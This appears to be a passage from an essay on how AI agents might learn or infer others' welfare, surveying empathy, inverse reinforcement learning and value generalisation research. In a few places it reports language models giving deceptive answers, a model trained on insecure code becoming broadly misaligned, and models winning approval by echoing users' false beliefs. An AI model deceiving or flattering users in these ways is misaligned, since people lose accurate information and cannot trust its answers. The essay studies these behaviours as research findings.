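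Elizabeth Harman and others replied that testimony can supply the missing knowledge. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can know that having one is very bad, because people who have had one say so. Richard Pettigrew suggested treating the unknown value like any other uncertain quantity. If 70 of 100 similar people rate an experience 8 out of 10 and the other 30 rate it 2, its expected value is 6.2, and a person can calculate this without knowing what the experience is like.

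Paul objects that an average may not apply to the person choosing. Her point about changed preferences is harder to answer. Becoming a vampire may change people's standards so that every vampire is glad to be one, and in that case their testimony shows only that vampires like being vampires.

An agent that judges someone else's welfare has one advantage because it can ask the person having the experience. A household assistant that has never had a fever can ask the feverish person how they feel, so it does not have to guess whether an average applies to itself. It still has to assume that the person's reports are reliable, and only induction can support that assumption. It gets no testimony from a dog or a newborn baby, or about an experience that nobody has had yet.

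### Whether learned rewards extend to others

People usually feel concern for others without reasoning their way to it, as when they wince at seeing someone get hurt. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that such empathy is a natural by-product of how brains learn, and that artificial agents might acquire it in the same way. Steven Byrnes quotes this argument at length and rejects it in *Against empathy-by-default*.

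An agent can experience only a few of the situations it has to evaluate. Millidge argues that it therefore needs a learned reward model, which predicts reward from the agent's internal representation of a situation, even an imagined one. An efficient world model will use the same concept of being hurt for every individual, so "I am hurt" and "Ahmed is hurt" will have similar representations. A reward model that has learned to give the first a low value will then tend to give the second a low value too, even if the agent's actual rewards are purely selfish. Millidge predicts that an agent will have more empathy for individuals who resemble it.

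Byrnes replies that the two situations have very different consequences for the agent, so it will learn to tell them apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both goes on liking feta just because they like tofu. Similarly, when I eat tofu, I taste it and feel full, but when Ahmed eats it, I taste nothing. Each time the model predicts a reward for me when Ahmed eats and none arrives, the error corrects the model.

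A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. In the model, the predicted reward is a whenever anyone eats tofu, plus an extra b if the eater is the agent. The agent's own meals give a reward of 1. If a and b both start at zero, an agent that has seen only its own meals will split the credit equally, so a = b = 0.5. It will then expect a reward of 0.5 from Ahmed's first meal, but get 0. If it corrects each number that contributed to a prediction by half the error, and Ahmed's meals alternate with its own, a shrinks by a quarter each round. After ten rounds, the value it places on Ahmed's meal is about 0.03.

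Byrnes concedes that some empathy of this kind may appear briefly in early childhood, and that the overlap in concepts lasts, so an agent can still understand Ahmed's meal by comparison with its own. But this understanding doesn't motivate the agent to do anything for Ahmed. Millidge accepts that strong training against the effect would probably remove it, and sees it as a starting point that designers could strengthen, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Byrnes's objection seems right for any agent that keeps learning only from its own rewards.

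Adults do feel for others, so something must prevent the correction. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes compares sympathy with fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. But the thought that a spider is nearby also triggers a real signal of displeasure, so the fear never produces an error to correct. He believes that thinking about a friend's suffering does the same. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) traces this to an innate circuit that responds when we think about another person. The circuit's effect depends on whether we regard that person as a friend or an enemy, so it can produce compassion or spite. Byrnes calls the details speculative. If he is broadly right, an artificial agent will not have lasting sympathy unless its designers build in a reward for it.

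Engineers can also try to increase the overlap directly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a small model and from 100% to 2.7% in the largest. This suggests that overlap affects behaviour, but the experiment measured honesty, and a model can be honest with people without caring about their welfare.

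### Agents that use themselves as a model

Several research groups have built agents that estimate another's welfare from their own values. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, did this in the most literal way. Their simulated robot imagines swapping places with another individual and asks how good that situation would be for itself. It then acts on a weighted average:

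β × (value of my situation) + (1 − β) × (value to me of being in the other's place)

The number β measures how selfish the robot is. In one test, the robot and a human collected nine batteries between them. The first battery each of them took was worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 and leaves the human nothing, whereas a five-four split is worth 7.4 in total. The robot divided the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. In another test, less selfish robots harmed a cat less often.

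Bussmann and colleagues point out that this works only when both individuals value the same things. Damage from a fall is bad for robots and cats, but a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, and a cat would not. Byrnes describes the same error in people, who can want others to be in situations they themselves would like.

Harsanyi's remedy was to imagine having the other's tastes as well. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that does something similar. In the paper's example, a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand someone else's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. The agent watches another agent's moves and learns to alter what the other sees, as little as possible, so that it would itself choose the action the other took. It then evaluates the altered scene by its own standards.

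In games where each agent collected pellets of its own colour, the learned network recoloured the other agent's pellets to match the learning agent's own. One game also had a switch that determined which agent could harm the other. The network redrew the switch as 0.76 on average when it was at 0, and as 0.24 when it was at 1, so it had roughly learned that the danger was reversed for the other agent. But the method depends on inferring the other agent's values from its choices, and this sometimes led to mistakes. The network sometimes redrew a button as a desirable pellet because the button stood in front of a door that the other agent was heading for.

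The method also places the other agent's values on the learner's own scale. Senadeera and colleagues count this as an advantage because the values can then be added up. But it assumes an answer to the problem of Ann and Ben, so an agent that feels everything mildly would conclude that everyone else does too.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such estimates could lead an agent to rescue someone even when this delayed its own goal. The simulation is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent receives reward only for reaching a goal quickly. It can get stuck in a vat itself, and it uses what it has learned from that experience to evaluate the situation of someone else in a vat. When the rescue required a detour, an agent with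 an empathy term based on this evaluation rescued the person in 99.8% of trials, compared with 0% for an agent without the term. A further term discouraged irreversible damage. With both terms, the agent left 99.2% of vats intact when nobody was inside, compared with 3.8% for an agent with only the goal reward.

These worlds are tiny, and in most of them the designers made sure that the agent and the other individual were alike in the ways that mattered. The experiments show that an agent can extend its own values to others when the analogy is good, but they provide little evidence about how it would notice a bad one.

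### From knowing to caring

Tong's agent helped because its designers added a term to its reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether knowing about another's need is enough to make an agent help. In the simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 0.1 probability of falling to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The possessor is trained to reduce its "drive", a measure of need that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.

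Possessors that could see the partner's energy level, but whose own drive did not depend on it, rarely passed food, just like possessors that could not see it. Others had a drive that included half of the partner's drive, and they learned to keep both agents alive. Passing food to a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by about 2.9, but it also leaves the possessor with a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises its own drive by about 0.3 on average. A possessor that gives the partner's drive a weight of one half gains about 1.5 from passing, which outweighs that risk, while one that gives it no weight gains nothing. Possessors that shared the partner's drive but couldn't see its energy level passed food too often, while those that could also see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

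Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Yoshida and Man's result separates this capacity from the motive to help. It does not show that knowledge could never produce the motive, because their agents could not reflect on what was worth doing.

Michele Campolo argues that reflection can lead an agent to act morally, and that any conscious agent with enough knowledge does so. The argument starts with an agent that can feel good or bad. False beliefs often prevent such an agent from getting what it wants, so it learns to reason reliably and to act on its conclusions. It learns what suffering is like from its own experience, and uses theory of mind to learn that others suffer too. It then recognizes that suffering matters no matter who experiences it, and acts accordingly.

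Campolo supports the last step with a thought experiment. You learn that you will suffer greatly unless you press a button, and you press it. Next, you learn that a stranger will suffer greatly unless you press it, and that you will feel no guilt or sympathy either way. Most readers would press it again. You are not in pain when you make either decision, so Campolo concludes that the same kind of reasoning about suffering leads to both. Thomas Nagel made a related argument in 1970, that someone who sees their own future pain as a reason to act, and who accepts that other people are equally real, must see other people's pain as a reason too.

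But everything an agent has felt is consistent with both "suffering is bad" and "my suffering is bad". This is underdetermination applied to values, and learning more about other people's feelings does not remove it. An agent that holds the second view can agree that the stranger's pain is exactly like its own and still have no motive to press the button. The thought experiment excludes guilt and sympathy at the moment of choice, but not the lasting concern for others that most readers bring to it.

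Campolo also offers a wager for an agent that thinks probably nothing matters, but gives a probability p to the view that suffering matters to degree V. For this agent, pressing the button has an expected importance of pV + (1 − p) × 0, which is greater than zero however small p is. A similar calculation works for any other value, such as the view that only the agent's own suffering matters, so the result depends on the prior probabilities the agent gives to different values. Campolo replies that no rival view is as convincing as the one based on how experiences feel. That may be true for people, but it is a claim about an agent's starting bias.

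The general objection is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012), the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. The AI understands happiness perfectly and can correctly predict that if it came to value happiness, it would be glad of the change. But it can also predict that there would then be fewer cubes, so it keeps its original goal.

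Campolo excludes such agents by limiting his claim to agents whose reasoning can change their values, and he proposes building "free agents" of this kind. A free agent has a world model and an evaluation of possible states of the world. The designer sets the first evaluation, and the agent then revises it by reasoning, as a religious person who becomes an atheist may stop valuing prayer. With this restriction, Campolo's claim hardly conflicts with Bostrom's thesis, which says only that agents like the cube-maker are possible. The remaining disagreement is about which values free agents would eventually adopt. Campolo says experiments should decide this, and he accepts that some agents may understand suffering and never care about it. Until such experiments exist, Yoshida and Man's result gives designers a reason to include concern for others from the start.

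That concern need not take the form of shared feeling. Jesse Prinz argues in *Against Empathy* that moral judgements do not depend on empathy, which is prone to bias, but involve other emotions, such as anger. Byrnes adds that sympathy can lead people to look away from suffering, because looking away also ends their own discomfort.

### Agents with different feelings or none

An agent without feelings can't use the argument from analogy, because it has none of its own to generalize from. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that such agents may be common among artificial minds, since an agent can choose actions by predicting their results without feeling pleasure or pain. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human player without feeling any pleasure. An agent whose feelings are very different from a human's could do worse than one with none. If the household assistant felt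 something like comfort, and its processor ran best at 10 °C, reasoning by analogy with itself would lead it to chill the room.

Such an agent can still use the other routes. It can learn from testimony that a migraine is worse than a bruise without having had either. It can work out from the physics of heat loss that a 40 °C room is dangerous. But it lacks the quick check people make when they ask whether they would mind something themselves, which often catches a mistake nobody thought to write down.

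Some philosophers think that this lack would prevent it from applying moral concepts correctly to new cases. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos, reaches 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, thinking he is going on in the same way. People rarely do this because they share reactions about what counts as the same, which are part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life. In 1981 John McDowell applied the idea to evaluative words. The acts we call "kind" may have nothing in common that someone who didn't share our concerns could describe. For example, telling a friend that their novel is bad can be kind, but it can be cruel the week after a funeral. A learner without those concerns could memorize thousands of examples and still misapply the word to new cases.

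This is a good reason to think that a moral learner needs an inductive bias like ours, but it doesn't show that only human feelings can provide one. Language models learn from text in which people also express their reactions and argue about hard cases. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that models learn some of the categories these reactions produce, since the model trained on insecure code seemed to group it with other ways of harming people. It had learned something about what people count as harm, and it used this to behave worse. McDowell's problem is likely to be most serious where human reactions are a poor guide. People don't share an octopus's form of life either, and they may wrongly project their own concerns onto it when they write about its welfare.

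## Inferring another's welfare from behaviour

An agent that has never felt cold can still notice that someone lights a fire every winter evening. If people usually choose what they want, and usually want what is good for them, their choices are evidence about their welfare, even to an observer that shares none of their feelings. This evidence is limited because different wants can lead to the same choice, people make mistakes, and they only have to choose among a few of the outcomes they care about.

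### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The reward here is a set of numbers that represents how much a person wants different things, not a signal an engineer supplies. An IRL algorithm needs a record of what the person did, a description of what each action leads to, and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how well the person chooses.

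The simplest behavioural model assumes that people always choose the best option. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common alternative called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but sometimes err at random. With two options, it implies that

ln(odds of choosing the first) = β × (value of the first − value of the second)

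The value of an option includes its later consequences, and β measures how consistently the person chooses. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when it is high the person almost always takes the better option. If someone lights the fire on 95% of evenings, the odds of lighting it are 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 3. If β is 1, a fire is therefore worth about 3 more to this person than no fire.

An agent that only imitated people would have nothing to imitate in a house without a fireplace, but one that knows what the person wants can work out what they would choose there. Economists independently developed nearly the same method, partly to predict choices in new situations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there were no records of how Danes would respond to a much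 lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and calculated what they would do under other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This is good evidence that IRL works at scale, though most new trips closely resemble old ones. The Danish prediction is a more ambitious extrapolation, but it comes from a simulation, not an actual reform.

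### One fire, several wants

A fire gives both warmth and light, so the person who lights it may want either or both. Suppose the fire's value is the value of its warmth plus that of its light, β is 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. From the record of fires, we can infer only that the two values add up to about 3. Each row below is one hypothesis that fits this record, with its predictions for a radiator, which gives only warmth, and a lamp, which gives only light.

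| Value of warmth | Value of light | Lights the fire | Turns on a radiator | Turns on a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | −2 | 95% | 99% | 12% |

The agent could never tell these rows apart by watching more evenings by the fire. But if the person moves to a house with a radiator and turns it on 73% of the time, only the second row still fits. The agent can then predict that the person would use a lamp on 88% of evenings, although it has never seen them with one.

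Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two further ambiguities. The first is that someone who wants nothing is indifferent between all actions, so any behaviour is optimal for them. The second is that multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the best choice unchanged, as with Ben's scores for room temperature. In the example, doubling β and halving all the values gives the same predictions, so this ambiguity doesn't matter when an agent predicts one person's choices.

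### Preferences and mistakes

The radiator settled the question only because we assumed we knew how the person chooses. Real people make systematic errors, so an agent may have to infer their wants and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine whether a preference for simple hypotheses is enough for this. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs.

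Consider again the person who asks for a room at 28 °C to cure an infection. At least five descriptions fit.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To get well | Plans sensibly, but believes that hot air cures infections |
| Nothing | Asks for 28 °C, whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what they do (1 point for each act they perform, 0 for any other) | Picks the act that earns the most points immediately |
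| To avoid doing what they do (−1 point for each act they perform, 0 for any other) | Picks the act that earns the fewest points immediately |
| To stay ill | Reverses their aims, then plans like the person in the first row |

We can extend each row to cover what the person would do in every situation. More generally, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour.

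Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a reward and planner, as in Solomonoff induction. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth rows nearly reach this minimum, since each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe, the second row takes 10,020, and the first row takes 10,300 because it also has to specify which acts are mistakes and how bad they are. A prior that halves with each extra bit then favours the second row over the first by a factor of 2^280.

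Nobody has proved that the reasonable description is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because human error is complex. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description has to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind, which suggests that behaviour alone does not contain the answer.

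Even if brains really do produce behaviour from something like goals and plans, simplicity could at best rank the reasonable reward and planner equal with the other rows. The shortest program for the behaviour may already contain that reward and planner, so that stating them would add almost no length, but the other rows would still be about as short. The last row is especially hard to exclude because it differs from the first only by two reversals that cancel out, which take very few bits to add.

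All five rows predict the same behaviour in every situation, so an agent that only wants to predict the person doesn't need to choose between them. An agent that wants to help does, because it should offer medicine if the first row is correct and withhold it if the last one is. What people say about their wants is also behaviour, so the result applies to it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable choice. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's mistakes. The assumptions act as an inductive bias towards certain views of human nature. A preference for simplicity does not supply this bias, but an agent could have it as background information. If the agent already knows a great deal about how people judge mistakes, the first row may be short relative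 to that knowledge, and so accessible in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning the behavioural model from cases where researchers already know the reward. They could pay people for correct answers to puzzles, record the errors, and allow for similar errors when inferring what other people want. This assumes that the puzzle-solvers mainly wanted the money and that people make similar errors in other situations. Skalse and Abate add that Shah and colleagues tried to learn behavioural models in 2019 and had significant practical difficulties.

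### What remains uncertain with a behavioural model

Later research on partial identifiability examines how much behaviour reveals if we do assume a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard models, an inferred reward may fail even in a new environment that differs only slightly from the old one.

Suppose, for example, that opening a bedroom window brings a pleasant breeze on half of all nights and street noise on the other half. The person opens it as often as we would expect if the average value were 1. A breeze could be worth 4 and noise −2, but the behaviour also fits values of 101 and −99. In a new house, the chance of a breeze is 49%. Opening the window there is worth 0.94 on average with the first pair of values and −1 with the second, so the person would be better off opening it only if the first pair is right.

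Behaviour also leaves it unclear which steps of a plan a person enjoys. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour reveals the reward only up to a potential, an amount that depends on the person's situation. An agent could add 5 points for entering the hall and subtract points for leaving it without changing the total for any route through the hall. If the person values each later step 10% less than the one before, the agent has to subtract 5.56 points. For a less patient person who halves the value of each later step, that deduction counts as only 2.78, so the hall wrongly appears to be worth a visit. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred at one level of patience may therefore fail at another. A small mistake about how patient the person is can cause a large error in the inferred reward, whereas a mistake about β only rescales it.

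These worst-case results allow rewards that are implausible for a person, such as a breeze worth 101. Limiting rewards to plausible values would remove many of the bad cases, as would evidence from more environments, if they are the right ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grid worlds in which a reward taught in the first layout works in both, but a reward taught only in the second can fail in the first.

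Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm choose the environments in which it watches a person perform a task. Earlier researchers had shown that as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about which reward the person is pursuing. The algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter in the other environments. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

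Villin and colleagues also prove that the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of observation. In an environment outside that set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the agent sees. For instance, the agent cannot learn how much someone minds noise by watching them use fires and radiators. The guarantees assume that the person chooses as the behavioural model describes, with a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the person chooses less well than the model predicts, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The method reduces the ambiguity in the table of fires and lamps, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because it assumes a model of how the person chooses.

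### How far known behaviour limits new behaviour

An observer who knows exactly what someone wants may still be unable to predict what they will do in a new situation, because that also depends on what the person believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much uncertainty remains. Their results are about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that correctly predicts the effects of its choices in a familiar setting and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The results also assume that the observer can see what utility each choice produces.

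In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two possible levels. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients are at the first level. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug that puts everyone at the first level. The familiar setting contains no evidence about whether the 60% who would otherwise have been at the second level would recover at the first.

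| | Recoveries among the 40%, as a share of all patients | Possible recoveries among the other 60% | Overall recovery rate the AI might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0–60% | 40–100% |
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 0–60% | 20–80% |

The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match everything observed in the familiar setting. One gives recovery rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, and the other gives 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

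The AI's choice becomes predictable if the new situation was common before. If 90% of patients had been at the first level, with the same results, the AI would expect treatment 1 to work for at least 90% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so it would certainly choose treatment 1. Observing the AI in several different settings also narrows the ranges. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

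The bounds widen if the AI pursues something that merely correlates with the utility we observe. Suppose that whenever a patient is healthy by our test, there is at least a 90% chance that the AI also counts the patient as healthy. Treatment 1 could then seem worse to the AI by as much as 64 points instead of 40. If we don't know how the two standards are related, we can infer nothing about the AI's choice from past behaviour. People usually pose a similar problem, because an observer has to infer what they want, and their beliefs may be false even in familiar settings. Still, the bounds allow for every world model that fits, however strange, and an observer with a sensible prior can often make a good guess where no guarantee is possible.

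### The value generalisation problem

People make such guesses about each other all the time, sometimes with great confidence. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, tries to explain how they do it and how a machine could do the same.

One approach to machine theory of mind assigns probabilities to combinations of a person's beliefs and desires. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Suppose that, from what we know of Ben, there is a 1% chance that he wants anchovies and a 99% chance that he wants tuna, and that he picks up the wrong can 3% of the time when he wants tuna. The two explanations then have weights of 0.01 and about 0.03, so there is about a 75% chance that he made a mistake. The prior about Ben's tastes and errors is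 the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think an agent needs.

Even if a machine interprets every act correctly, people's behaviour reveals their attitudes to only a small share of the outcomes they care about. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such undemonstrated values from demonstrated ones the value generalisation problem. A value here is an outcome together with a number for how the person would judge it if they encountered it, so people can have values about things they have never considered. The problem becomes more serious as machines become more capable. A program that chooses songs needs information only about taste in music, while a very powerful agent could bring about outcomes that no one has ever faced.

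Statistics can solve part of the problem. For example, Spotify can predict that someone will like an unfamiliar band because people with similar tastes like it. De Font-Reaulx objects that many values depend on highly personal circumstances, and that an unprecedented outcome has no earlier cases to generalize from. The objection about unprecedented outcomes is weaker against language models, because they learn from text in which people discuss catastrophes that have never happened.

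De Font-Reaulx's own solution starts from the observation that most of our values are instrumental, meaning that we want one thing because we think it will help us get or avoid another. Most of us know nothing about how Emmanuel Macron's cousin feels about scorpions, but we can be confident that this person would not want one in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily safety, which almost everyone values. Hume described a similar chain, in which a man exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain.

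In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, the value it has apart from its effects. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own. Suppose that Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and that she believes vaccination would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her. Then

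V(vaccinated) = 0 + (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = +6

If she were already immune, vaccination would make no difference to her risk and its value would be 0.

The probabilities in the formula must describe what would happen if someone brought o about, as with interventions in a causal model. If vaccinated people also wash their hands more, their lower flu rate is partly due to handwashing, and that part should not be attributed to vaccination. The sum should also include only direct effects. If missing work is part of what makes flu bad, the −100 already covers it, and adding missed work as a separate effect of vaccination would count it twice.

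We can also use the same reasoning to infer more basic values from choices. Suppose Miriam gets vaccinated even though the time and discomfort make her 2 points worse off. If she chose sensibly, 0.06 times the badness of flu must be at least 2, so flu must be at least 33 points worse for her than staying well.

### A disease no one has met

Suppose that a new virus appears. Nobody has ever shown an attitude to it, but doctors expect it to cause a week of fever in everyone who catches it and permanent breathlessness in 5% of them. From Miriam's other choices, an agent has learned that she values a week of fever at −50 and permanent breathlessness at −2,000. If neither would happen otherwise, and catching the virus matters to her only through these effects, its value is

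−50 + (0.05 × −2,000) = −150

A vaccine that cut her risk of infection from 20% to 2% would be worth 0.18 × 150 = +27. Although the disease is new, its effects are familiar, so we can use the formula to calculate the disease's value from theirs.

The household assistant can treat the 40 °C day in the same way. If it has learned from the person's other behaviour that they want to stay healthy, it can infer from the physics of heat loss that they would not want the room at 40 °C.

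These predictions are only as good as the basic values they start from, and behaviour underdetermines those values. Miriam may have had the vaccination to avoid the flu, to please her doctor or to meet a condition of her job. An agent that picks the wrong explanation will carry the error into every value it derives. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar criticism of IRL, which might infer that Miriam simply enjoys being vaccinated. An agent that inferred this would give her an injection even if a nasal spray protected her equally well and hurt less. But the criticism does not apply to all IRL. An algorithm whose model of the world includes the flu can attach the reward to staying well and treat vaccination as a means to that end, much as the Danish study treated a car purchase as one step in a longer plan.

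Miriam may also be wrong about how the world works. If she believes the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 10% to 15%, the formula gives V(vaccinated) = −5 and correctly predicts that she will refuse. An agent therefore needs to know her beliefs as well as the facts to predict her choices. She may not have any beliefs about the new virus yet, in which case the agent has to guess what she would come to think.

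Some values are not instrumental. De Font-Reaulx lists the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among the things people care about. Someone who wants tigers to survive may not expect to gain anything from it, and their attitude to flu or scorpions would not reveal this wish. The formula includes such values in r(o) but does not help predict them. It also does not help predict how people would value experiences unlike any they have had, such as Paul's example of becoming a vampire. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that brains calculate expected value, which supports the claim that many values are instrumental. This evidence does not show how many basic values there are, and if there are thousands, an agent will miss many of them.

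The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone shares the relevant basic values. An agent could also predict people's reactions to it statistically, from their reactions to spiders and snakes. The structured account does better with exceptions. If the agent knows that someone breeds scorpions and keeps them in secure tanks, it can work out that this person's safety is not at risk and that a scorpion in the bedroom may be welcome. It is less clear that the account would help predict whether someone would want to live for 300 years, since people with similar everyday values disagree about that.

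### Preferences that rest on false beliefs

An agent that predicts someone's preferences perfectly may still not know what is good for them. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who values smoking because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health, and who would not smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help this person to smoke.

Suppose smoking gives a person 10 points of pleasure and raises their risk of a serious disease by 15 percentage points. Two people smoke for different reasons.

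| | Value of the disease | Believed rise in risk | Value of smoking by the smoker's own beliefs | Value of smoking with the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed smoker | −400 | 0 points | +10 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
| Informed smoker | −50 | 15 points | +2.5 | 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 |

Giving the misinformed smoker a cigarette satisfies their preference but makes their life worse by their own basic values. Hedonists can agree if the disease causes more pain than smoking gives pleasure, and so can desire theorists who count only fully informed desires. The table also suggests estimating welfare from preferences by keeping the person's basic values and replacing their false beliefs with true ones. If the vaccine really reduces Miriam's risk from 10% to 4%, this correction changes the value of vaccination for her from −5 to +6.

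This correction assumes that the agent is right about the facts and that people's basic values would stay the same if they learned those facts. It also goes against common practice. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), standard methods for training AI on human judgements treat users as if they knew everything, rather than as learners who may hold false beliefs. Language models then win approval by repeating users' assumptions. An assistant trained on the misinformed smoker's approval would learn to supply cigarettes.

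Even an agent that tries to correct for false beliefs has to know whether a smoker cares about their health but doesn't know the risk, or knows the risk but cares little about their health. Daily cigarette purchases fit both explanations equally well. If people act on what they learn, the two kinds of smoker would behave differently once told the true risk, because only the misinformed one would then have a reason to stop.

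## Testing and correcting beliefs about another's welfare

An agent can find out why someone smokes by telling them the true risk and seeing whether they stop. The same approach can correct many mistaken beliefs about another's good. The agent uses its current theory to predict how a person will react, observes the reaction or asks about it, and revises the theory if the prediction was wrong. This resembles Popper's trial and error. It works only if the agent's mistakes produce reactions that it can notice before the damage is permanent. The agent does not need to share the person's feelings or start with the right theory.

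### Predicting, observing and revising

Suppose the household assistant believes that 22 °C is comfortable for the person whatever their health. A rival theory is that comfort depends on how far the person's body temperature is from its target, which rises at the start of a fever. The assistant gives the first theory a probability of 80% and the rival 20%. One evening the person shivers at 22 °C. If the probability of shivering is 5% under the first theory and 80% under the rival, the theories now have weights of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the rival's probability rises to 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 80%.

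The assistant can then choose a test on which the theories disagree, such as offering the person a blanket. The rival theory predicts that they will want it, and the first predicts that they will not. Asking whether they were comfortable at 22 °C last week, when they were well, would not help, because both theories predict that they would say yes.

A failed prediction shows that some belief was wrong, but not which one. The person may be shivering from fear, or the thermometer may be broken. The test also checks only the person's reaction. If they gladly take the blanket, the assistant has good evidence that it makes them more comfortable, but weaker evidence that it is good for them, since a thick blanket may trap heat that a feverish body later needs to lose.

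### Railton on moral learning

Children may learn ethics through a similar cycle, as the philosopher Peter Railton argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). Infants form expectations about objects and people, and when an outcome differs from what they expected, they pay attention and revise. An infant may begin by assuming that other people's minds are like its own, but this leads to wrong predictions when they differ. To predict people better, the infant has to represent their mental states separately from its own. Children first grasp that others can want different things, then that they can believe different things, and later that they can hold false beliefs and hide their emotions. Failed predictions could likewise correct a robot that expects a cat to enjoy being plugged into a wall socket.

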